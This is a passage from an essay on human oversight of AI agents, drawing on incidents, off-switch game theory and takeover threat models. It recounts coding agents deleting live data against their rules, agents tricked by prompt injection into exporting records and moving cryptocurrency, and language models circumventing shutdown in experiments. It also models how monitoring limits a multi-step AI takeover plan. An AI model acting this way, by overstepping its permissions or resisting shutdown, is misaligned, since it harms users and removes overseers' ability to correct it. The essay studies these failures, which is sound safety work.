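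Of the 60 cases in which people saw a failure but had no time to stop it, 54 involved highly autonomous systems. This fits the timing condition, because an autonomous agent can complete many steps before anyone looks. Still, Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusion from the difference. Their incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the highly autonomous ones come from the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. Journalists' choices about what to report may also have affected the numbers.

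The counts cover only reported failures, so they don't show how common each kind is. Failures that a company catches internally or that nobody notices rarely reach a public database, so the study can't show how often overseers succeed. It also uses "agent" broadly, to include the Bing chatbot, Amazon's Alexa speaker and Tesla's Autopilot. But the incidents do show that each kind of failure happens in practice, in systems that were plainly making mistakes.

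### Control from outside the conversation

People who regained control in these incidents generally did so by a different route from the one they used to instruct the agent. A German man's Alexa began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and it played until his neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. After a Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and ignored his attempts to change the subject, Microsoft limited the length of its conversations. Summer Yue, too, had to go to her computer to stop OpenClaw.

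Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain this by describing a prohibition in a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others". The prohibition reaches the agent in the same form as every other instruction. An agent that has misread or lost one instruction may do the same with the next, whereas unplugging the machine does not depend on the agent's interpretation.

The researchers support this finding with examples but don't count how many interventions succeeded by each route. The sample is also biased towards the finding, because when someone types "stop" and the agent stops, there is usually no harm and so no incident to report. The examples are good evidence that instructions can fail just when an overseer needs them, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens.

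A stop command can arrive through the same channel as other messages, as long as something other than the agent's own judgment carries it out. OpenClaw's hard-coded "stop", for example, arrives through the ordinary chat.

Many products offer few options between running fully and shutting down. The software company Figma disabled an entire design tool because it kept reproducing Apple's weather app. Overseers who can only turn a system off must give up all its useful functions to stop one fault.

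### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. The company's founder, Crane, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

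The agent ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token, a digital key that authorises commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also delete data. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API, which programs use to give the service instructions. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the database and the backups stored with it were gone in nine seconds.

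The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. After carrying out a deletion, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected. This explanation was clear but came too late for anyone to prevent the deletion.

If Crane had been watching the agent's screen, he would have had nine seconds to read the command, realise that it referred to the live data, decide to intervene and reach the agent. The command cannot have looked obviously wrong, since the agent had mistaken the volume for a test copy. Once Railway had accepted the command, stopping the agent would have achieved nothing, because the deletion was running on Railway's computers.

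The first sign of trouble was arguably the agent's search for a token in a file unrelated to its task. Software that raised an alarm at that point might have given overseers more time to act, although Crane does not say how much more.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That was far too late for a nine-second window, but well within the 48 hours that Railway gave customers to undo the deletion of a volume through its website. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum about a volume lost on April 13, an employee explains that this period did not apply to deletions through the API. The same mistake by the same agent could therefore have left a window of nine seconds or 48 hours, depending on whether the command went through the API or the website.

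PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data from separate copies, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the recovery came too late for the rental firms whose customers had turned up that Saturday to collect cars.

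### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Having more time to act doesn't help if overseers take the wrong action. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading. The program was conventional software, not AI, but the case is unusually well documented. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the facts. It is an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

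Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July the company installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with this signal arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth kept sending out smaller orders without registering that the originals were already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second.

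From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the whole loss. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large and growing position in one of Knight's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms and did not display the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

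The technology team then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The SEC does not explain why, but they presumably suspected the most recent change. Orders with the reused signal now activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well, which made the problem worse.

This intervention took effect while there was still harm to prevent, but it failed because the staff were wrong about the fault. Acting in time is therefore necessary for success but not sufficient, since a fast action with the wrong effect can shorten the time that remains. If the loss had built up evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million.

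Knight could have disconnected the router from the market without first diagnosing the fault. It owned the servers and had the authority to do this. However, it had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, staff had to work out during the emergency when to disconnect, which the company could have decided months earlier.

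### A right to stop without the means

Overseers can have authority on paper without being able to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

The Carnegie Mellon collection describes an Australian telephone company whose bot for managing network faults kept sending technicians to places where nobody needed them. The staff saw the mistake and had the authority to stop it, but their attempts failed. Each failed attempt added to the harm, because the bot kept sending out technicians, and stopping it later would not recall those already on the road.

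An organisation can check for this gap by asking the person in charge to stop the system on an ordinary day. If that person has to phone someone else for a password, the wait for an answer counts towards the time needed to stop the system.

### A switch too costly to use

Overseers may also have a working switch and be unwilling to use it. Suppose stopping a system costs $100,000 and a failure would cost $1 million. An overseer who compares expected costs should stop the system once the chance of failure exceeds 10%. If stopping it comes to cost $500,000 because more customers depend on it, the threshold rises to 50%. The overseer then waits for stronger evidence, which uses up the time available to act on the error.

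*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines the extreme case in which an AI outside human control has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. Vermeer asks whether the United States could defeat such an AI quickly and alone, and considers options including shutting down the internet and destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space.

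Industry, finance, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces all rely on the internet, so shutting it down would itself do severe harm. It would also be hard to do. One method is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run its central servers. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. That delay alone could exceed the time available to act on the error. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

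Physically cutting the network is no easier, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables in operation or planned. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from the affected computers without the internet to coordinate their work.

The nuclear option relies on the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion high above the ground, which can burn out circuits. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings might still protect much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack, and the pulses would also damage the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI.

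Vermeer concludes that these tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis. The study shows that a means of stopping a rogue AI is of little use if it would destroy things that the people who control it depend on. It doesn't show that such an AI would be unstoppable, because it is a preliminary study of a hypothetical AI and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer expects those measures to work better when people can identify specific targets.

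### Influence open to outsiders

Some weaknesses let people who aren't responsible for an agent influence it. In one of the Carnegie Mellon incidents, someone sent a financial firm's agent a request worded like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. No one had to approve the export, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left. In another incident, an attacker got into the control panel of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make the agent transfer cryptocurrency worth about $106,200.

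Both agents were fallible in a way that attackers could exploit reliably enough to profit. The owners plainly had no control, and the attackers still had none in the sense of TS 8200, because nobody had authorised them.

Attackers also have the advantage, regardless of skill, of choosing when to act. They can prepare for weeks without the pressure of an intervention window, and they can often try again if an attempt fails. Overseers have to respond when the agent goes wrong, whether or not they are ready, and they care about the damage it does before they stop it.

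In principle, the financial firm could have used the same weakness to stop its agent, by sending it a routine-sounding request. But keeping that option would have meant leaving the weakness open to everyone else. An authenticated stop command would let the firm stop the agent without that risk.

### The permissions that Kiro inherited

Authority can also pass from an overseer to the agent. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug when it decided to delete and recreate its working environment. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, this took a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

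AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes. According to The Decoder, employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineer in this case did not need a second approval, so Kiro did not need one either.

Amazon disputes that AI was at fault. In a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

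The two accounts differ over blame, but both describe permissions that were too wide, which is the important point for control. Requiring a second approval gives a person time to notice a mistake before it does any harm. The agent inherited the engineer's exemption from this requirement, so nobody had that time. Amazon is probably right that a person or another tool could have done the same damage, which supports the view that control depended on the permissions and not on the quality of Kiro's work.

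### Control without fast people

Nobody can reliably read and stop a command in nine seconds. People can still control an agent that acts this quickly by deciding in advance which commands to block and building those decisions into the systems around it.

Limited permissions are the simplest way to do this. If Crane's token had worked only for web addresses, Railway would have refused the command to delete the database, and the timing condition would not have mattered. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all carried full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Permissions can also limit the kinds of action an agent can take. When a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had been able to search but not pay, it would have returned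 a list instead.

An automatic halt can stop an agent even when the agent has permission to act. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. If they had grown evenly, and all in that account, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. Power Peg itself used to stop when an order was filled, until 2005, when Knight moved the function that counted the shares and did not retest the old code.

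A halt needs a measurable sign of trouble and a threshold chosen beforehand. A low threshold will stop the system on busy days when nothing is wrong, and staff who tire of this may raise the threshold or switch off the halt. Knight's router produced far more orders than it received, which is easy to count. Counting would not detect an agent's error if it deleted the wrong database with a single valid command.

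For such cases, reversible actions help more. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers could now also undo deletions made through the API within 48 hours. An overseer who checks once a day would have time to notice the loss and reverse it.

Somebody must still notice the error within the 48 hours, and many actions cannot be undone. The financial firm could not recall its 45,000 records. In another incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place when its user asked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that an undo function works only if the action preserves whatever is needed to reverse it, so designers have to plan for this before the agent runs.

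They are also sceptical of approval steps as a general remedy. An agent may skip the step or inherit an exemption from it, as Kiro did, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. This prevents the first two problems, but the owner may still approve a request without reading it.

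The person watching the agent often doesn't control these safeguards. Crane could choose his tokens and keep a separate backup, but only Railway could make a deletion through its API reversible. Before Railway made that change, even an overseer at PocketOS who knew every flaw in the agent would have had only nine seconds to act.

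## Errors about goals and the off switch

An undo period or a stop command protects people only if the agent doesn't interfere with it. An agent that is wrong about what people want, and doesn't allow for being wrong, has a reason to interfere because it will treat an attempt to stop it as an obstacle.

Stuart Russell points out that a superintelligence would fail at its objective if people switched it off. The same is true even of a robot told only to fetch coffee. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he proposes building machines whose only purpose is to realise human values, but which start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. Such a machine would have a reason to keep its off switch working, since a person who reaches for the switch is probably preventing something bad.

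### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Russell was one of the authors. A robot is considering a single action, which has a value u for a human. The human knows u and the robot does not, but the robot's aim is to get the best outcome for the human. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth u.
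- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth u, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Both players are idealised. The robot calculates the expected value of each option without error and always takes the best one.

A rational human allows the action if u is positive and switches the robot off if u is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, u or 0, which mathematicians write as max(u, 0). For every possible u, this is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

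E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

where E stands for the average over all the values that the robot considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that u might be positive and might be negative.

If a robot assigns equal probability to an action being worth +10 or −6, the expected value of acting is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. If it instead defers to the human, who prevents the bad outcome, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

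A robot that is certain the action is worth +2 expects 2 from acting and 2 from deferring, since it assumes that a rational human will agree. If the human might make a mistake, the robot expects less from deferring than from acting. The last column of the table assumes that the human makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time.

| What the robot believes about u | Acting | Deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time |
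|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −6, with equal odds | 2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Certainly +2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The certain robot acts without asking because it expects a value of 2 from acting and only 1.8 from asking. Suppose it is wrong and the true value is −6. The human would have stopped it nine times out of ten if asked, but the robot's mistake removed its reason to accept correction.

The uncertain robot puts the same average value on the action but still defers, and would until the human's error rate reached 37.5%. A robot can stop deferring without being completely certain. If it thinks the action is worth either +2 or −6, and the human errs 10% of the time, it defers only when it gives −6 a probability above about 3.6%.

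Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that is overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also say that a robot should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Overseers face a difficulty because a robot that is wrongly confident does the same calculation as one that is rightly confident.

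The robot must also treat the human's decision as evidence about u. If it considers the decision uninformative, deferring just gives it the expected value of acting when the human allows the action and 0 otherwise. For example, if the robot gives equal odds to +10 and −6, and the human allows the action at random half the time, the robot expects 2 from acting and only 1 from deferring, so it acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

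### Carey's counterexamples

The theorem assumes that the robot starts with correct beliefs about what the human might want and draws correct conclusions from what the human does. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch precisely when assumptions like these fail. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what the human finds rewarding.

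In Carey's examples, what the human wants depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and gives orders that let the robot infer it. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, the robot has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

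The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. Each of these has a payoff of −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. Even if every other case had the maximum payoff of 2, the average would be −0.6, so the human would do better not to use the robot.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot expects a value of at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. By its formula, no sensible human would order a shutdown, so the order looks like one of the random slips it expects people to make occasionally.

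The faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as Russell's proposal requires, but only about the parameter θ. The mistake is in the formula, which the robot treats as certain. Carey concludes that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter before the theorem could replace a working shutdown button.

Carey then changes the robot so that it always carries out a shutdown order, whatever it has calculated. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A correct robot takes the safe action, which gives 1. A faulty robot ignores the first order but has to obey the second, which gives 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the robot is worth using again.

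This works only while the robot can't get around the command. In a further example there is a path that avoids the one place where the human can order a shutdown. The faulty robot takes it, and the average is negative again. Carey tries two ways of changing the robot's rewards to prevent this:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot shut down, but a correct robot does the same and accomplishes nothing.
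- Under utility indifference, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, shutting down earns the robot exactly what it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version this works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

Carey recommended a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The module must be able to override the rest of the system. The system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have some small incentive to keep it. These conditions must hold even if the programmers have made large errors elsewhere. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one. Engineers would still have to get the module right, but they would not need a flawless account of human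 values.

### Replies from the game's authors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again including Russell, took up part of this question in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a few months before Carey's paper. They simulated a robot that receives orders and infers from them how much a human cares about various features of an action.

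If the robot's model lacked features that mattered to the human, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and the human could end up worse off than with a robot that obeyed blindly. If the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to make robots "err on the side of obedience" for the time being.

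They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether the orders fit its model. If too many don't, it keeps obeying.

Carey answers that a robot can pass this test and still be badly wrong. Suppose a human always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats them as a single action. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the test. Once the trial period ends, it picks the worse action every time, so if the better action was shutting down, it will ignore shutdown orders.

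Russell defended the approach more broadly in a short exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start. He said designers should start the AI with weak beliefs that leave many goals open. Even if these beliefs excluded the true goal, they might include one so similar that pursuing it gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit. Russell thought this would probably still be far better than what people could achieve unaided.

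Carey's faulty robot breaks Russell's rule because it gives the correct formula no probability. So the counterexample doesn't apply to a robot built as Russell recommends. But Carey doubts that anyone can build one, since reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values takes far too much computation. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain the same error. Milli and colleagues' advice makes such errors less likely to matter but cannot rule them out.

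### A robot that has learned enough

Another objection applies even if the robot's uncertainty is broad. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but it might do better by avoiding shutdown, learning what it needs by observing people, and then acting on that knowledge. The LessWrong page *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference and adds that a robot which foresees that it will learn enough later has a reason to resist shutdown now.

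Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and another source could easily change the result. In the earlier example, where +10 and −6 are equally likely and the human errs a tenth of the time, deferring has an expected value of 4.2 for the robot. If the robot could disable the switch, find out the true value in some other way and act only if that value was positive, its expected value would be 5 minus any loss from finding out. It would therefore disable the switch whenever that loss was less than 0.8.

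In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot's obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. This benefits the human if the robot has learned the right values, but if it has settled on the wrong ones, the human can no longer correct it.

Russell replied that waiting and observing is also an action, which might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the robot is sure that waiting is harmless, it should announce that plan too and let the human veto it. Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops exploring before it is certain, once it expects no more useful evidence. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance.

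Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, did not side with Russell or Yudkowsky, but said their disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that cannot be corrected. Yudkowsky's argument holds if this can happen, and Russell's holds otherwise. People want an off switch mainly in case the AI's model is wrong, so Russell's argument is weakest when the switch is most needed.

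### Uncertain robots that still do not defer

A robot may be right to doubt itself and still bypass the human. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell again among the authors, give each player information that the other lacks. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot has code that works on just one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

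| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair average 1.75 if the robot runs the older code without asking, since that can do little harm, and asks only about the newer code. Bypassing the human is therefore sometimes the best policy for both, even when the robot has made no error and the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the robot knows. Short of that, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less.

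Whether a robot should ask a human before acting also depends on how reliably it receives the answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, the expected value is 10 if it books and 18 if it asks first. If it is more confident that the booking is good for her, and puts the range at −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5. Neth points out that a noisy connection might turn Alice's "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. The less confident assistant does better by asking until the connection reverses about 31% of her answers, but the more confident one stops asking at about 1.2%.

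A robot may also observe a person's action correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of four blocks. The person wants the other shape, but the robot believes they probably want an L. With two blocks in place, it is the person's turn. Putting a block on top would fit only the L, so the person's only good move is to put one at the side. But that is also one of two equally good moves for the L. If the robot gave the right shape a 30% chance beforehand, a move to the side raises this only to 46%, so the robot finishes the L. Whenever the robot initially gives the wrong shape more than a two-thirds chance, the person cannot stop it from finishing that shape by any move with the blocks.

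Lazarski and Fernández Fisac change the robot so that it assumes people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L would have made the clearer move of placing the block on top, so the robot now takes a block at the side as evidence for the other shape. The robot's initial uncertainty is the same in both versions, but the person can correct the robot only in the second.

### Accepting correction whatever one believes

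Being fallible, representing oneself as fallible, and being built to accept correction are three different things. Carey's robot with the sign error is fallible, but that gives the human no control over it. A robot that assigns a reasonable probability to −6 represents its own fallibility. This can make it defer to the human, but only if its doubts cover the mistake it has made, it regards the human's decisions as a good guide and reads them correctly, the human knows enough, and it has no better way to learn. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists several of the same conditions and treats human override as a penalty that doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

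Carey's hard-coded robot accepts a shutdown order even when it is certain the order is a mistake. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Nate Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible system as one that cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". This makes the creators' judgement decisive, so the agent's errors about its goal do not matter, although errors in the mechanism that makes it comply still do.

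Designing an agent to accept shutdown can make it less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses agents that other researchers trained to have no preference between a short run and a long one. Such an agent gains nothing by avoiding an early shutdown, whatever it believes about its task. In one test, the agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to extend the run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button if that brings more coins. The indifferent agent chooses between the two lengths at random, even if the longer run would offer a thousand times as many coins.

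Thorstad questions whether designers need to accept this drawback, because a shutdown request is itself evidence. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but prefer to drop it once its owner says so. An AI agent that would rather keep running might likewise change its preference when someone urgently tells it to stop. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which relies on the agent caring what people want and taking the request seriously. Carey's faulty robot tries to serve the human but dismisses the request as a mistake.

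### From idealised robots to language models

All these robots are idealised agents with explicit probabilities, numerical values for every outcome and a rule for choosing between them. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind today's language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The theorems therefore show which arguments for deference are valid, but they don't predict what a deployed agent will do when somebody tries to stop it.

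Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

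A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the team explained that a more capable system would replace them, which would be odd if they had been trying to preserve themselves. More likely, they thought the user most wanted them to finish the problems. If so, misunderstanding the user's priorities was enough to make them harder to stop.

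## When imperfection does help overseers

An AI system's errors can help its overseers even when nobody can trigger them on demand. An error-prone system may make mistakes while carrying out a harmful plan, causing the plan to fail. Its mistakes may also reveal a problem while the system is still too weak to do much damage, which gives people time to repair it. Meanwhile, people can use the same technology to strengthen their defences. Writers who doubt that AI will overpower humanity have made serious arguments based on each of these points.

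### Errors limit what a system can achieve

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control partly because errors cost money. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, had the best safety results and pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

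In this argument, errors give companies a reason to pay for control, but they don't provide the control itself. That reason is also weaker when the errors harm other people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, noting that mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies neglected safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. They count social media as a recent case in which market forces were not enough. It is much harder to show what a recommendation algorithm did to its users than to show that a faulty car caused a crash.

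Companies will also tolerate many errors if their staff can check the results. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, rely heavily on agents that fail or need help on more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

Errors may also spoil a harmful plan directly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period, a method notorious for producing unintended goals. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the course. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open-ended real world.

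In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable gets past obstacle after obstacle and takes over the world. Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence is not the same as power and that each of these successes is far from guaranteed. Even a moderately superhuman AI might struggle to invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to allow for its own ignorance and "overengineer its technology to work regardless of any lingering uncertainty". Human engineers do the same when they build a bridge to carry several times its expected load, so that an error in the calculations need not bring it down.

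### A plan with 20 steps

An AI system's errors can protect overseers when a harmful plan has many steps. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each step independently works 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the plan. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the system would fail almost two times in three.

If the system can try five times without anyone noticing its failures, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all five tries fail is 0.64⁵, or about 11%.

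Now suppose that after each failed try there is a 90% chance that overseers notice it and end the attempts. The system gets another try only if the last one failed and nobody noticed, which has a probability of 0.64 × 0.1, or 0.064. The chance of success over five tries is

0.36 × (1 + 0.064 + 0.064² + 0.064³ + 0.064⁴) ≈ 0.38

| How often overseers notice a failed try and end the attempts | Chance that one of up to five tries succeeds |
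|---|---|
| Never | 89% |
| Half the time | 53% |
| 90% of the time | 38% |
| Always | 36% |

The system's error rate is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from monitoring and the power to stop. If each failure had a 90% chance of ending the attempts, the figure would be 38% even with unlimited tries.

The AI's chance of success never falls below 36%, because overseers who react only to failures cannot prevent a first try that works. To lower it further, they have to catch the plan while it is going well. If they also had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the plan at each successful step, a single try would succeed only 13% of the time.

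These figures assume that the steps succeed or fail independently and that one failed step ruins the plan. If one condition decides every step, so that all 20 work in 95% of tries and none work in the rest, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent but the system can recognise a failed step and redo it once, it gets each step right 99.75% of the time, and the plan again succeeds 95% of the time. Coding agents routinely rerun commands that fail, so 36% may be far too low for a capable agent.

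The tries may not be independent either. If a plan fails because of a fixed flaw, five unnoticed tries are no better than one. If the system learns from a failure and cuts its errors from 5% of steps to 1%, its next try has an 82% chance of success.

Overseers can also have fixed flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their monitoring misses every failure of this kind, and otherwise it catches them all. The chance of success over five tries is then 41%, slightly more than the 38% in the table. Imperfection also helps overseers only if the tries come one after another. If five copies of the system start at once, noticing that one has failed helps only if overseers can stop the other four before they finish.

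### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower people without being far above human level, because there could be so many of them. He imagines a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person could do remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each with the same computing power. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

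These systems could make as many mistakes as people do, but human armies and revolutionaries make mistakes constantly and some still win. A large population of AI systems can make many attempts, check its own work and absorb losses, so errors that would ruin one agent's plan give overseers much less protection against the whole population.

Karnofsky considers what the systems could do if they coordinated against humanity. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would, and leaves the reasons to other posts. Copies of one model also share its systematic errors, so a flaw that makes one copy fail may make the others fail too.

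Extra tries also add little if overseers notice most failures and can end every attempt. Karnofsky doubts that overseers could do this. He agrees that AI systems would have a harder time because people can switch off servers, but he expects a large enough population of AI systems to find some protection from shutdown. He calls his account of how this might happen speculative.

### Misbehaviour that comes to light early

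Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it make important decisions. Their example is a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A system that misunderstood its instructions this badly would never get the chance to turn the world into paperclips, as an AI does in a well-known thought experiment.

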